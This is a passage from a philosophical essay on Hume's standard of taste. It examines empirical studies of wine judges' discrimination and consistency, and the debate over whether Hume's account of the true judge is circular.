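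Supertasters may also have less practice and comparison, since people who avoid strong flavours know fewer of them. But Bartoshuk says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Q & A With Psychological Scientist Linda Bartoshuk* that supertasters also get more extreme pleasure from food, so they may feel its merits more keenly as well as its faults.

The little evidence about working critics is mixed. The psychologist Charles Spence recounts in The Psychologist that he gave a tasting strip to the American food critic Jeffrey Steingarten, who turned out to be a non-taster. The wine writer Jancis Robinson found a similar strip oppressively bitter, Steinberger reports, which suggests that she may be a supertaster. Slate raised the possibility that, on demographic grounds, the ideal wine critic would have low sensitivity, but warned against relying too heavily on these categories. The two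 cases suggest that a critic can win a reputation with either low or high sensitivity, though they are weak evidence, and fame does not show that a critic judges well.

According to one published solution, a critic's personal taste is separate from their critical taste, and education can improve their critical taste. Supertasters would then make good judges of food as long as they had special training. A supertaster who disliked bitter beer could learn to recognise when its bitterness suited the style and recommend it to people who enjoy that style.

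This describes a useful critic, but it is hard to reconcile with Hume, because trained supertasters would set their own feelings aside and rely on what other people enjoy, or on rules others have drawn from that enjoyment. Whoever designed the training would also need to know already how bitter a good beer should be. The solution fits Hume better if the training changes what supertasters like, so that they come to enjoy the bitterness they used to avoid. Many people learn to like coffee this way, but it would take experiments to find out whether most supertasters could.

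Hume accepts that a very delicate palate can be "a great inconvenience" to its owner and to friends. He denies this of a delicate taste for wit or beauty, because he considers it the source of the finest pleasures people can have. In his earlier essay, though, he says that careless passages disgust people of delicate taste as much as masterly ones please them. A reader who winces at every clumsy sentence may get less from a great but untidy novel than a reader who doesn't notice the clumsiness. Hume also finds a "false delicacy" in readers who are shocked by harmless old customs, so a strong reaction to something really in the work is not always a sign of good taste.

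Hume also considers it blameless for sound critics to weigh the same faults differently. Some are very sensitive to blemishes, while others pardon "twenty absurdities and defects" for one moving stroke. Two critics could therefore taste the same trace of leather in a wine and disagree about how much it matters, and finding the key would not show that either was wrong.

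## How well do real experts do when their discrimination is tested?

Sancho's kinsmen each gave one correct report about one cask. Those reports could have been lucky guesses, so a proper test of delicacy needs repeated trials and an estimate of how often someone with no ability would pass. Wine suits such tests better than novels because an experimenter can pour the same wine twice without the taster knowing, whereas readers recognise a book they have just read.

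### The triangle test

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and drink, often use the triangle test. A taster receives three glasses, two of which hold the same wine, and has to pick the odd one out. The right answer is known in advance, so scoring the test doesn't require an opinion about which wine is better. Tasters don't need the vocabulary to describe the difference either.

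One correct answer means little, since a person who tastes no difference will still be right a third of the time. The experimenter therefore runs several trials. If a taster guesses on all of 12 trials, the probability of exactly k right answers is

C(12, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(12 − k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 12. Adding the probabilities for 8 to 12 right answers gives about 0.019. Including 7 raises the total to about 0.066. Scientists usually want a result that guessing would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, so a taster needs at least 8 right answers out of 12.

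Among 100 tasters who noticed no difference, about two would still pass. The test also fails people with some ability. A taster who really notices the difference in half the trials, and guesses in the rest, has only a 63 per cent chance of getting 8 right. Failing a short triangle test is therefore weak evidence of a dull palate.

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes two tests by Roman Weil in which tasters tried to pick the odd glass out of three. In the first, the two wines differed only in vintage. The influential critic Robert Parker had rated one vintage excellent or better and the other average or worse. Tasters picked the odd glass 41 per cent of the time. The second test compared a producer's reserve and regular bottlings, and 40 per cent of tasters chose correctly. In both tests, the better-regarded wine cost roughly ten times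 as much. If everyone who noticed the difference answered correctly and everyone else guessed, only about 10 per cent noticed it, because a third of the remaining 90 per cent would guess correctly, bringing the total to 40 per cent.

Weil also found that the tasters who answered correctly were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one. This is little evidence about whether people who taste a difference prefer the wine that experts prefer, because few of these tasters probably did taste one. On the same assumption about guessing, around three-quarters of the correct answers were lucky, and people who taste no difference should split evenly between the wines.

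### Scoring the same wine again

Wine judges have to grade wines as well as tell them apart. Nobody can look up the correct grade, but an organiser can check whether a judge gives the same wine the same grade again. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) analysed four years of such checks at a Californian competition. Each panel of four expert judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle, without knowing which samples were the repeats. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, and only about 10 per cent kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

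The differences of age and temperament that Hume considers blameless can't explain these results, because each judge's own scores conflicted within one flight. The tasting conditions might explain them, since a strong wine can affect how the next one tastes and a palate tires over 30 wines. Hume asks for verdicts given in good conditions, so he could say that the judges' taste was better than their scores, though that would not help a shopper who relies on the medals.

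Wine competitions also agree poorly on which wines deserve medals. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) examined more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 that had entered more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those gold medallists won nothing in another competition. Winning gold in one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold in another. The organiser of a Los Angeles County competition called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

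Chance alone can produce many gold medals. If every competition gave gold at random to one wine in ten, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 41 per cent chance of winning at least one gold. However, wineries presumably enter wines that they think can win, so the judges may mostly have been comparing wines of similar merit, the cases in which Hume thought verdicts were least settled. Hodgson's comparison therefore does not show that judges would fail to separate a fine wine from a bad one.

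In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested that expert judges should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa. This statistic equals 1 when a judge repeats every score exactly and 0 when the scores match no better than chance, and it penalises large discrepancies more than small ones. In each of two studies, his own and a similar one by Gawel and Godden, fewer than 30 per cent of the judges met this standard. The percentage depends on where the cut-off is set.

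*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) turns the idea into a formal test and gives the probability of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. This supports the suspicion that how long a critic has practised is a poor guide to how much they have gained from it.

Even a judge who passes may be reliable only about some wines. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted three blind pours of one Sauvignon Blanc, three of one Pinotage (a South African red), and five other wines of each kind. The researchers expected people who scored the repeats reliably to score the other wines reliably too. The results largely supported this for Sauvignon Blanc but hardly did for Pinotage. An organiser who screens judges with a white wine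 may therefore learn little about how they will judge reds.

### Price and colour

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people enjoy expensive wines more than cheap ones when they don't know the prices. At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines, which cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. They rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great, and neither they nor the people serving them knew which wine it was. About 12 per cent of the volunteers had some training, such as a sommelier course.

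Untrained tasters liked the expensive wines slightly less. When one wine costs ten times as much as another, the researchers' model predicts that untrained tasters will rate it 4 points lower on a 100-point scale and trained tasters will rate it 7 points higher. The evidence for any positive link between price and rating among trained tasters is weak, though. Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

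Price is a doubtful measure of quality, so the difference between the groups does not establish that training improves taste. Goldstein and colleagues cite research finding that Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. Trained tasters who prefer more expensive wines may simply have learned to like what influential critics like. The researchers also leave open whether training changes people's taste or attracts people whose taste was already different.

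Knowing the price can change how much people enjoy a wine, and seeing its colour can change how they describe it. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), in *The Color of Odors*, gave 54 tasters a white Bordeaux and a red one. The tasters listed words for the smells, such as honey and citrus for the white and blackcurrant and cherry for the red, and marked which wine had more of each. A week later they received their own lists again, with the same white wine and a glass of it dyed red. They gave most of the red-wine words to the dyed white.

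The experiment is weaker evidence against experts than it first appears. The tasters were undergraduates studying wine at the University of Bordeaux, and they had to say which of two wines smelled more of, say, blackcurrant when the only obvious difference between the wines was colour. The results show that people go by colour when wines smell nearly alike, but not that they would still do so if the smells clearly conflicted with the colour. In other tests, Morrot and colleagues found that people who smelled wine without seeing it told red from white about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

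The dye may not have been quite undetectable either. Fifty other people compared the dyed and undyed wine in 300 triangle tests, using opaque glasses, and were right 120 times. Morrot and colleagues concluded that the dye had no smell, but guessing would give about 100 right answers, and 120 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. If we correct for guessing as before, people noticed the dye in about one test in ten, too seldom to explain why the tasters' descriptions changed so much.

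### Evidence in the experts' favour

A wine writer on the website Wineanorak defends experts by arguing that nobody would pass the Master of Wine and Master Sommelier examinations, which include blind tasting, if experts could not tell wines apart. The writer adds that the Australian Wine Research Institute regularly tests winemakers and show judges, some of whom are very good and consistent. In response to Hodgson's results, the writer says that blind tasting at a competition is difficult and that many competitions lack good enough judges.

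This defence is compatible with Hodgson's figures, since about one judge in ten scored the repeats consistently. Some of those judges may have been lucky, which an organiser could check by retesting them. The examinations are good evidence of discrimination because an examiner knows what is in each glass. For the same reason, they mainly test whether candidates can recognise a wine, and a candidate could identify a Chablis without having any useful opinion of it.

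Well-known critics also agree with one another more than amateurs do. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, compared ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines by 14 professional critics or publications and 120 users of Vivino, a wine-rating app. The average correlation between two critics' ratings was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with 0.27 for two amateurs. Critics who scored erratically could not agree this well, because random errors would lower the correlation.

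The critics may have done better than Hodgson's judges because they were more skilled, or because the Bordeaux wines differed more in quality. But some of their agreement could have come from knowing a château's reputation or one another's opinions. Blind repeats rule out both influences, so testing the same critics on unlabelled samples would give much stronger evidence of delicacy.

### Grading a judge without an answer key

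Blind repeats measure only consistency, so a judge who gives every wine a silver medal would get a perfect result without tasting anything. A good judge should also score different wines differently.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two requirements. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* recommends it for fields without gold answers, and points out that these are usually the fields in which people need experts. The formula is:

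CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

An analyst calculates discrimination by averaging a judge's scores for each wine, finding the variance of those averages (a measure of how widely they are spread) and multiplying it by the number of times the judge scored each wine. Inconsistency is the variance among repeated scores for the same wine, averaged over all the wines. If the scores are unrelated to the wine, the two quantities tend to be similar and the index is around 1.

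Suppose that three judges each score three wines twice:

| Judge | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 82 | 86, 88 | 92, 94 | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| B | 80, 88 | 91, 83 | 86, 94 | 18 | 32 | 0.56 |
| C | 80, 80 | 87, 88 | 95, 95 | 112.5 | 0.17 | 675 |

Judge A's average scores for the three wines are 81, 87 and 93. The variance of these averages is 36, and doubling it gives a discrimination of 72. The two scores for each wine have a variance of 2, and dividing 72 by 2 gives an index of 36. Judge B uses much the same range of scores but changes a wine's score by eight points when it is served again, and does no better than chance.

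Researchers have tried the index on tasks that have right answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances, and the researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball rolled. The golfers' ranking on the index correlated at about 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy. Among twenty students doing hard mental arithmetic, the correlation was about 0.46. A high score on the index is therefore some evidence of skill, though far from proof.

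A low or unremarkable score is harder to interpret. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flying weather. In their first study, the three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and flying experience made no difference to scores. The index alone can't show whether experienced pilots are no better at this task or the index failed to measure what they know.

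Judge C, who has by far the highest index in the table, weighed the bottles without tasting the wine and gave the heaviest one the highest score. Blind tasting would stop C, but not a judge who scored wines by how dark they looked in the glass. An organiser could use black glasses, but only after deciding that colour should not count. Some drinkers think colour is part of a wine's appeal, so this decision already involves a view about what makes a wine good.

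The index also does not measure the direction of a judge's preferences. If Judge A reversed the scores, giving the first wine 94 and 92 and the last 82 and 80, the index would still be 36. As with the leather in the kinsmen's wine, one judge could enjoy a trace of oak and another hate it, and both could do equally well on every test of this kind. An organiser would need other evidence to decide which of them to trust.

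Organisers can be more confident about whom to reject. If a judge gives the same wine a gold medal and then a bronze under fair conditions, at least one verdict is unreliable, whatever makes a wine good. Hume asked how to tell true judges from pretenders, and blind repeat tastings can expose some pretenders without anyone knowing which wines are best.

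## Is Hume's account of the true judge circular?

Blind repeat tastings do not show which judges prefer the better wines. To find those judges, an organiser apparently has to know already which wines are better, in which case the organiser has little need of judges. Critics of Hume's essay think his theory has the same problem identifying good judges of art.

Windsor traces this charge to S. G. Brown, who in 1938 accused Hume of an "elementary logical fallacy". By 1984 it was so familiar that Jeffrey Wieand could speak of a "notorious circle". Later writers usually start from Peter Kivy's article *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), which Babich (2019) reprinted in *Reading David Hume's “Of the Standard of Taste”*. Kivy sets out the circle in three steps:

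1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones who have the five marks.
3. Critics who have the five marks are the ones who approve good works.

Hume says something close to the first two, but never the third. Kivy gets it by asking how anyone could tell that a critic has the marks. If the only way is to see whether the critic likes good works, we are back at the first step. The charge therefore depends on whether an observer can check each mark in some other way. Hume's wording gives reason for suspicion, because he describes delicacy as a quick perception "of beauty and deformity", practice as the contemplation of a "species of beauty", and comparison as the weighing of "degrees of excellence".

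### Four complaints

People who call the essay circular may have any of four complaints in mind:

- Hume's definition is circular. "Good work" means a work that true judges approve, and "true judge" means someone who approves good works, so neither term has a settled meaning.
- Hume's method is circular. The terms may be clear enough, but nobody can find a true judge without already knowing which works are good.
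- Hume's account leads to a regress. Deciding whether a critic has good sense or delicacy takes a further value judgment, which needs support from another, and so on without end.
- Hume has not shown that the marks are merits. Even if we could pick out everyone who has them, we would still need a reason to think that these people judge art better than others do.

A definition can be sound even if we have no way to identify who meets it. "The tallest person in the room" has a clear meaning even when the room is too dark to see who that is. Hume's definition of the true judge looks sound, since most of the marks don't involve approving good works. The objection to his method of identifying true judges is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier commentators such as Brown and James Noxon tended to see a circle in the essay, while those who follow Kivy tend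 to see a regress.

### Which marks are in the circle?

Kivy defends Hume by considering each mark separately. Good sense, freedom from prejudice and delicacy are useful in many activities besides criticism, so we can recognise them in people who have never expressed an opinion about art. People show good sense in conversation or at work. Someone who can set aside private interests in a moral dispute can presumably do the same with a poem. For delicacy, Kivy relies on its supposed link with delicacy of passion, which faces the objections already discussed.

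Kivy thinks that two of Hume's five marks of a true judge, practice and comparison, are circular, but that the other three are not. We must be able to recognise beauty to know whether a critic has often contemplated some species of it, and we must know what is excellent to know whether a critic has compared different degrees of excellence.

Carroll argued in 1984 that Kivy was too lenient with Hume. (One survey lists Carroll among Hume's defenders on this point, but Windsor says this is a mistake.) If delicacy of passion is a different ability from delicacy of taste, as Carroll thought, then Kivy has given no way to recognise delicacy outside art. The problem extends beyond delicacy itself, because practice and comparison only train delicacy.

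Windsor agrees that Hume's account of delicacy is circular but argues that his accounts of practice and comparison are not. Hume often uses "beauty" and "excellence" for any degree of artistic value, as when he says that even the most vulgar ballads have some harmony. Critics who had seen only fine works would also struggle to judge how bad a bad one is. Windsor concludes that practice and comparison require acquaintance with enough works of enough different kinds, and an observer can check whether a critic has this without ranking the works.

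A review of Babich's collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reaches a similar view with a different argument. Comparison can mean comparing works by the same artist, from the same school or on similar subjects. An observer doesn't need to know which paintings are best to find out whether someone writing about a Titian has seen his other paintings and those of his Venetian contemporaries.

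This seems right, and it reduces the earlier worry that an observer must rank works to check a critic's range. If someone has read five hundred novels from several countries and centuries, some are almost certainly better than others, even if the observer can't say which. The sample might still leave out the very best novels, and Hume wants critics to know "the highest excellence of the kind". The sample also doesn't show how much the critic learned from it, but that is a fact about the critic, and psychologists could look for evidence of it.

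Delicacy is harder to defend against the charge of circularity. To test for it, we need to know which qualities naturally please or displease, and our only evidence is people's feelings about art, which conflict. We can't resolve the conflict by counting only the feelings of delicate people, because we would already need to know who they are.

Kivy's partial defence still helps an observer, because screening for good sense, fairness and wide experience would rule out many bad critics. But a true judge needs all the marks, not just these. Suppose ten people pass the screening and split six to four over a new novel. The four may be the only ones who noticed what is wrong with it, and the screening would not show that.

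### Hume's appeal to fact

Hume answers that whether someone has the marks of a true judge is a question of fact. He adds that everyone will agree that a critic with these marks is "valuable and estimable".

People disagree about which critics to trust, but Hume thinks everyone admires good sense, delicacy and fairness, so he makes these the marks of a true judge. Shelley notices that Hume argued the same way when he drew the rules of art from works that everyone admires.

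This answers the complaint about definition. A critic either has good sense or lacks it, and having it is not the same as liking the right poems. This also shifts a dispute from the poem to its critics. Two readers who disagree about a poem may still agree that one critic read it carefully and another skimmed it.

It doesn't follow that anyone can find out the facts without relying on taste. Whether a piano is in tune is a question of fact, but without a tuning fork or other instrument, we would have to ask people with good ears, and we might have no way to identify them except by whether they heard the piano correctly. Delicacy could be like that. Christopher MacLachlan, whose essay Babich also reprints, complains that Hume dramatically raises the question of where to find true critics and then abandons it. That is a little unfair, because several paragraphs earlier Hume says that the best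 way to ascertain delicacy is to appeal to models and principles that nations and ages have agreed on. Whether this answer is circular depends on whether those models are independent of the judges.

The claim that all mankind will agree is more doubtful because, as Hume himself remarks, words such as "elegance" already carry approval. In morals, he adds, whoever invented the word "charity" taught people to be charitable more effectively than any lawgiver who made it a rule. MacLachlan points out that the same applies to criticism. "Good sense" and "delicacy" are words of praise and "prejudice" is a word of blame, so agreement that critics should have the first two and avoid the third may show only that people speak the same language.

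Hume could reply that he also describes the marks in plainer terms. A critic with practice has read the work more than once, and saying so isn't praise. But people may not agree that a good critic needs the marks described this way. Windsor mentions the American art critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for refusing to practise with a painting before giving his verdict. Windsor also suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense. Plain descriptions of the marks are therefore more informative than words of praise, which convey very little, but they don't win everyone's approval as words of praise do.

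### The regress of value judgments

Kivy argues that Hume escapes part of the circle but faces an infinite regress. He imagines that Smith admires a poem and Jones doesn't. Smith cites a critic who praised it, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. For Hume this is progress, because the two are now arguing about a fact. Kivy disagrees, because saying that someone has good sense expresses approval as well as describing them. Smith and Jones could know all the same things about the critic and still differ in their attitude to him. If Smith defends the critic as a careful reasoner, Jones can ask what makes the reasoning careful, and the same problem arises again because "careful" is also a word of praise.

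Smith would be arguing in a circle if he had to defend the critic by saying that the critic likes good poems, because that would bring him back to the disputed poem. In the regress, he never returns to the poem but always has another value judgment to defend.

Windsor answers that Kivy has confused identifying a quality with approving of it. A burglar's victim can see that the burglar planned the job intelligently. In the same way, Jones can test whether a critic follows the plot, remembers earlier chapters and spots a contradiction, whatever Jones thinks those abilities are worth. The regress stops there because the test results are facts.

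As with Kwok's objection about examiners, the remaining difficulty is in certifying critics. An examiner can report that one critic answered 18 of 20 questions about a novel correctly and another answered 11. Someone must still decide whether 11 is enough for good sense, and Jones may want a higher pass mark than Smith does. But they don't need a pass mark to compare the two critics, and comparisons may be all Hume needs, since he only wants to prove that tastes are not all equal.

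Kivy is ultimately less critical of Hume than the word "regress" suggests. He thinks critics' credentials are relevant and can settle a dispute when they clearly favour one side. If two critics have equally good credentials and still disagree, there are no further facts to appeal to, and no reasoning can decide between them. An anonymous reviewer complained in 1757 that Hume had left his readers as uncertain as he found them. Kivy suggests that Hume could have replied with Aristotle's remark that an educated person looks for only as much exactness as the subject allows.

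### Why should these marks count as merits?

Even if we had a perfect test for all five marks of a true judge, Nick Zangwill's objection would remain. He asks how we can know that these are good qualities in a critic unless we already understand what makes an aesthetic judgment correct. The philosopher Thomas Leddy, who defends Hume against Zangwill, quotes him asking what makes some judges better than others, if not that they produce better judgments.

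Hospitals can find out whether experience improves diagnosis by comparing the diagnoses of senior and junior doctors with the results of later tests. To find out whether practice improves taste, we would have to compare the verdicts of practised and unpractised critics with the correct verdicts, but for Hume the correct verdicts are whatever the true judges say. Kivy is probably right that fools seldom make good critics and clever people usually do, but nobody could have checked this without first knowing who the good critics are.

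Zangwill uses food to argue the point. A gourmet can have fine discrimination, long practice, wide comparison and Hume's other marks, yet someone who dislikes smoked salmon is not missing something in the way that someone blind to the beauty of the Alhambra is. If these marks give the gourmet no authority over what other people eat, Zangwill sees no reason why they should give a critic authority over what other people read. In a 2014 reply to Leddy, he added the example of heavy metal, which has many sub-genres that he can't tell apart. He says that someone who can may be a better judge of the music, but that this ability is far from enough to make someone a true judge.

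Leddy replies that people argue about restaurants as much as about buildings, so the gap between food and art is smaller than Zangwill thinks. He also borrows Shelley's argument, from another article, that someone who notices everything I notice in a work, and more, perceives it better than I do, and that this superiority chiefly gives a true judge's verdict its authority. Zangwill answers that noticing is only half of taste for Hume. The other half is feeling, and perceiving more doesn't make a feeling more appropriate. The case of the supertasters supports Zangwill, since they detect more in coffee than other people do but aren't authorities on it as a result.

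A follower of Hume could instead answer that human nature makes some works apt to please us, and that a true judge's marks remove whatever gets in the way. The marks would then be merits for the same reason that healthy eyes are merits in a judge of colour. Zangwill finds this the most natural reading of Hume, but thinks that while evolution might explain why salmon pleases us, it would not explain why Milton should please us more than Ogilby. Leddy thinks an evolutionary explanation is easy to begin, because a species that took no pleasure in invention or accurate representation would not have lasted long. That could explain why people have a taste for poetry at all, but much more is needed to explain why Milton should please them more, and more still to show that someone who prefers Ogilby has made a mistake rather than an unusual choice.

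Zangwill's own view would not help anyone identify a good critic. As a realist, he holds that a verdict is correct when the object really has the beauty ascribed to it, and that good judges are those who tend to give correct verdicts. His definition isn't circular, because it explains good judges in terms of beauty, not the reverse. But an observer would have to know which objects are beautiful to pick out these judges, so the method of finding them is still circular. Leddy makes much the same point by asking how anyone could guarantee that a work is good without relying on a good judge.

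Windsor thinks Zangwill's problem is deeper than the circularity, and that Hume's appeal to universal agreement does not solve it. He suggests replacing the single list of marks with one for each art, based on what the people who make and enjoy that art have come to value. This makes agreement more plausible, since opera lovers may well agree about what an opera critic needs. But someone outside that group would have little reason to accept their list.

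### Can a circle be harmless?

Two of Hume's defenders accept that his account is circular but deny that this is a serious problem. Wieand says the circle affects only what we can know. True judges might still make it true that some works are beautiful and others ugly, even if we had no good way of identifying them. Wieand concedes that such a standard would be useless in practice.

Windsor also objects that Wieand leaves us no reason to believe that there *is* a standard. Hume thought that an idea means something only if we can trace it to experience. Windsor concludes that asking whether true judges exist is the same as asking how to identify them.

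That last step goes too far. Someone who hears that a lottery ticket has won knows there is a winner without knowing who it is. Hume says he has proved only that some people have better taste than others, and general evidence might show this before anyone could name those people. But people believe there is a lottery winner because they know how lotteries work. Hume would need similar evidence that does not come from the judges, and Wieand's distinction, though sound, doesn't supply it.

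Noxon (1961) thought the circle was true to history. Works survive because the people who care most about art admire them, and connoisseurs earn their reputations by appreciating such works. This is not paradoxical, because the two processes alternate. A critic praises an unknown poet, the public comes to agree, and the critic's reputation rises, so their praise of the next poet carries more weight.

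Windsor answers that Hume wants to show that some tastes are better than others, not to write a history of reputations. Noxon's description of how critics and works became famous cannot show that they deserve their fame. It would equally fit an academy that admits only painters whose work its members like and hangs only its members' paintings, even if all the paintings were bad.

Circular reasoning isn't always faulty. Strictly speaking, Brown was wrong to call it a logical fallacy, because "Homer is a good poet, so Homer is a good poet" is a valid argument, though it can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. Windsor cites the philosopher Michael P. Smith for the view that circular arguments can even be virtuous if they are informative. A dictionary that explains "buy" by "sell" and "sell" by "buy" helps only someone who already knows one of the words.

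Kivy's three steps can be informative. For example, a reader who is already sure that Milton is a fine poet can look for critics who appreciate Milton, then follow their advice about poets the reader hasn't read. The reader learns something new this way, but only by relying on an opinion about Milton that comes from outside the circle.

The same procedure does not settle a dispute. Suppose that Ann admires only Milton and Bea admires only Ogilby. If Milton is the good poet, then Ann is the good judge, and her approval confirms that Milton is good. The same reasoning applies if Ogilby is the good poet and Bea the good judge. Both answers are consistent, and the circle gives no reason to prefer either.

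The mutual dependence of works and judges is not in itself a problem. The equations x = 10 − y and y = 10 − x have infinitely many solutions because the second only repeats the first. If we change the second to y = x ÷ 4, each number still depends on the other, but the only solution is x = 8 and y = 2, because the new equation adds information.

Hume needs something that does the same for works and judges. Statisticians have tried to use the judges' agreement with one another for this. Hume relies on works admired across nations and ages. These could settle the matter between Ann and Bea if both accept the works as good, and if the works did not become famous through the judges they are supposed to identify.

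## Can lasting admiration identify good art without the judges?

Homer had admirers long before anyone asked which critics had delicate taste. Windsor builds a defence of Hume on this fact. If lasting admiration is enough to identify some good works, we can use those works to find the judges without first relying on the judges to find the works.

### Windsor's chain

On Windsor's reading, Hume's argument runs in one direction:

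1. Some works go on pleasing people in many nations and ages. Anyone can learn from history which works these are, without knowing who has good taste.
2. People draw the rules of art from these works by observing which qualities please and which displease.
3. The rules show who has delicacy, because delicate people respond to the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others.
4. People who have delicacy and the other four marks judge works that are too new to have lasted.

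Suppose a theatre manager in 1757 wants advice about a new tragedy. The manager notices that in the ancient tragedies people still admire, each character speaks and acts as that kind of person would. The manager then gives several critics an obscure old play in which a cautious counsellor makes one rash speech. Only one critic objects to the speech, but the others, on rereading it, agree that it is out of character. The manager now has some reason to prefer that one critic's opinion of the new tragedy, without having had to assume that the critic had good taste.

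The chain fails if the judges also make the rules. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares true judges to judges in common-law countries, whose decisions help to make the law, and argues that the true judges' verdicts largely constitute the rules of art. Wieand gave the judges a smaller role, as guides to what the rules are. Windsor rejects both views. If we need the rules to find the judges, the rules can't come from the judges' verdicts, and the judges can't guide anyone to the rules until somebody knows who the judges are.

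Suppose a group of critics decides that tragedies must not contain jokes. If we then test people's delicacy by whether jokes in tragedies bother them, the group will pass and anyone who enjoys the gravediggers in *Hamlet* will fail, whoever has the better taste. Common-law judges don't face this problem, because a government appoints them and we can find out who they are without reading their rulings, whereas nobody appoints Hume's judges.

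Windsor's position is a little too strict, though. Judges we had identified by rules drawn from Homer could propose new rules for testing later judges. This would not be circular, because the first judges would owe their position to Homer's readers, but later judges might inherit the first judges' mistakes.

Windsor argues that Hume needs judges even if the rules come before them, because a rule identifies only one beauty or blemish at a time. We can know that the disciple's hand is too large in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* and still know little about how good the painting is. A list of masterpieces can't replace the judges either, because it does not measure works that aren't on it. A judge can take in all the parts of a new work and compare the whole with others of its kind. Shelley had said that Hume prefers the rules but has more confidence in the judges. Windsor thinks the opposite,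 since Hume can be no more confident in the judges than in the rules that identify them.

This explanation leaves a gap in the chain. The rules can show that a critic notices faint qualities, but not that the critic weighs them well against one another, which we also need judges to do. The critic who noticed the rash speech might still overrate tragedies with consistent characters and dull plots. Comparison and good sense should help a critic weigh a work's qualities, but the chain does not establish that they do.

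In 2002, Jerrold Levinson proposed a shorter argument that identifies critics directly from masterpieces. His true judges are the people who can appreciate an art's masterworks to the fullest, and this ability is also his reason for taking their advice about other works. His argument doesn't need rules, which is an advantage because Hume states so few. But Windsor holds that admiring a masterpiece doesn't test a critic's delicacy, because the critic has to point out qualities that others miss, and we need rules to confirm that these are merits or faults.

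Levinson's version suggests a way to test how well critics weigh a work's qualities. An examiner could mix passages from long-admired but little-read books with passages by forgotten authors of the same period, then ask critics to rank them without being told who wrote them. A ranking would count as correct if it placed the passages from the admired books higher. The test would work only if the critics did not recognise the passages and the admired books were in fact better.

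*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* offers a rival reading of the two standards, interpreting the rules in light of Newton's methods of analysis and synthesis. If the paper is right that the joint verdict includes blameless differences, we might still find the judges through Windsor's chain, but we should not expect them to agree on one assessment of each work.

### Who keeps a work alive?

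The argument depends on whether lasting admiration is independent of the judges. Hume's remark that people of delicate taste convert others to good authors is a reason to doubt that it is. If admiration for Homer spread from such people, it may add little to the evidence of their opinions.

Pavel Zahrádka, writing for the European Society for Aesthetics (2014), makes a similar objection to Levinson. He argues that works enter the canon, the works a culture treats as its best, only when critics recommend them, and that those critics earned their authority by recognising works that earlier critics had put in the canon, and so on without end.

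Readers kept *The Pilgrim's Progress* in print despite Hume's low opinion of Bunyan, so it is a counterexample to the claim that works become canonical only through critics. Robson notes in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that most modern critics prefer Bunyan to Addison, so in this case the critics came to share the public's opinion.

Caravaggio is a more difficult case for Windsor. Caravaggio's work was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Historians often blame attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter who wrote about Caravaggio's life. Hume could accept that explanation, since he expects envy to distort judgments for a time. But historians also tend to credit Caravaggio's revival to a single critic, Roberto Longhi.

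Windsor replies that a work passes the test of time if it wins lasting and general approval, even if a critic first had to point out what was good about it.

This answers the charge of circularity, because an observer can find out that people admire Caravaggio without deciding whether Longhi was a true judge. Whether their admiration is good evidence depends on how Longhi persuaded them. If, for example, he got people to look at the lighting and they then enjoyed it for themselves, their pleasure is new evidence. If they admire the paintings only because experts do, their admiration adds nothing to Longhi's opinion, however many of them there are.

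Robson makes the same point about critics, whose agreement is weak evidence of a work's quality if later critics copy earlier ones. Suppose fashion alone gives a mediocre poem a 50 per cent chance of winning admiration in any one period. Its chance of winning admiration in each of five independent periods is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent. If the last four periods copy the first, the chance is still 50 per cent. Robson thinks critics are independent enough, because they often reject what earlier critics praised and few works keep their reputation for centuries.

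Agreement over a long time removes many accidental influences. Nobody alive is a friend or rival of Sophocles, for example. Robson cites a study of music competitions, which found that the order in which musicians performed affected their success even when it was random. Over several centuries, people encounter a work in so many settings that effects like this should largely cancel out, but an influence that works in the same direction in every period will remain.

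Caravaggio's case also shows that the result can depend on when the test is applied. Someone who applied it in 1850 would have found about two hundred years of neglect, and Hume doesn't say how many ages or nations are enough. Robson suggests treating lasting admiration as evidence that a work is good, but not treating neglect as evidence that it is bad, because works get lost and people ignore some artists for their sex, race or class. This suits Windsor's chain fairly well, since the chain needs only some good works to start from. But rules about faults also need examples of what displeases, and neglected works can't provide them.

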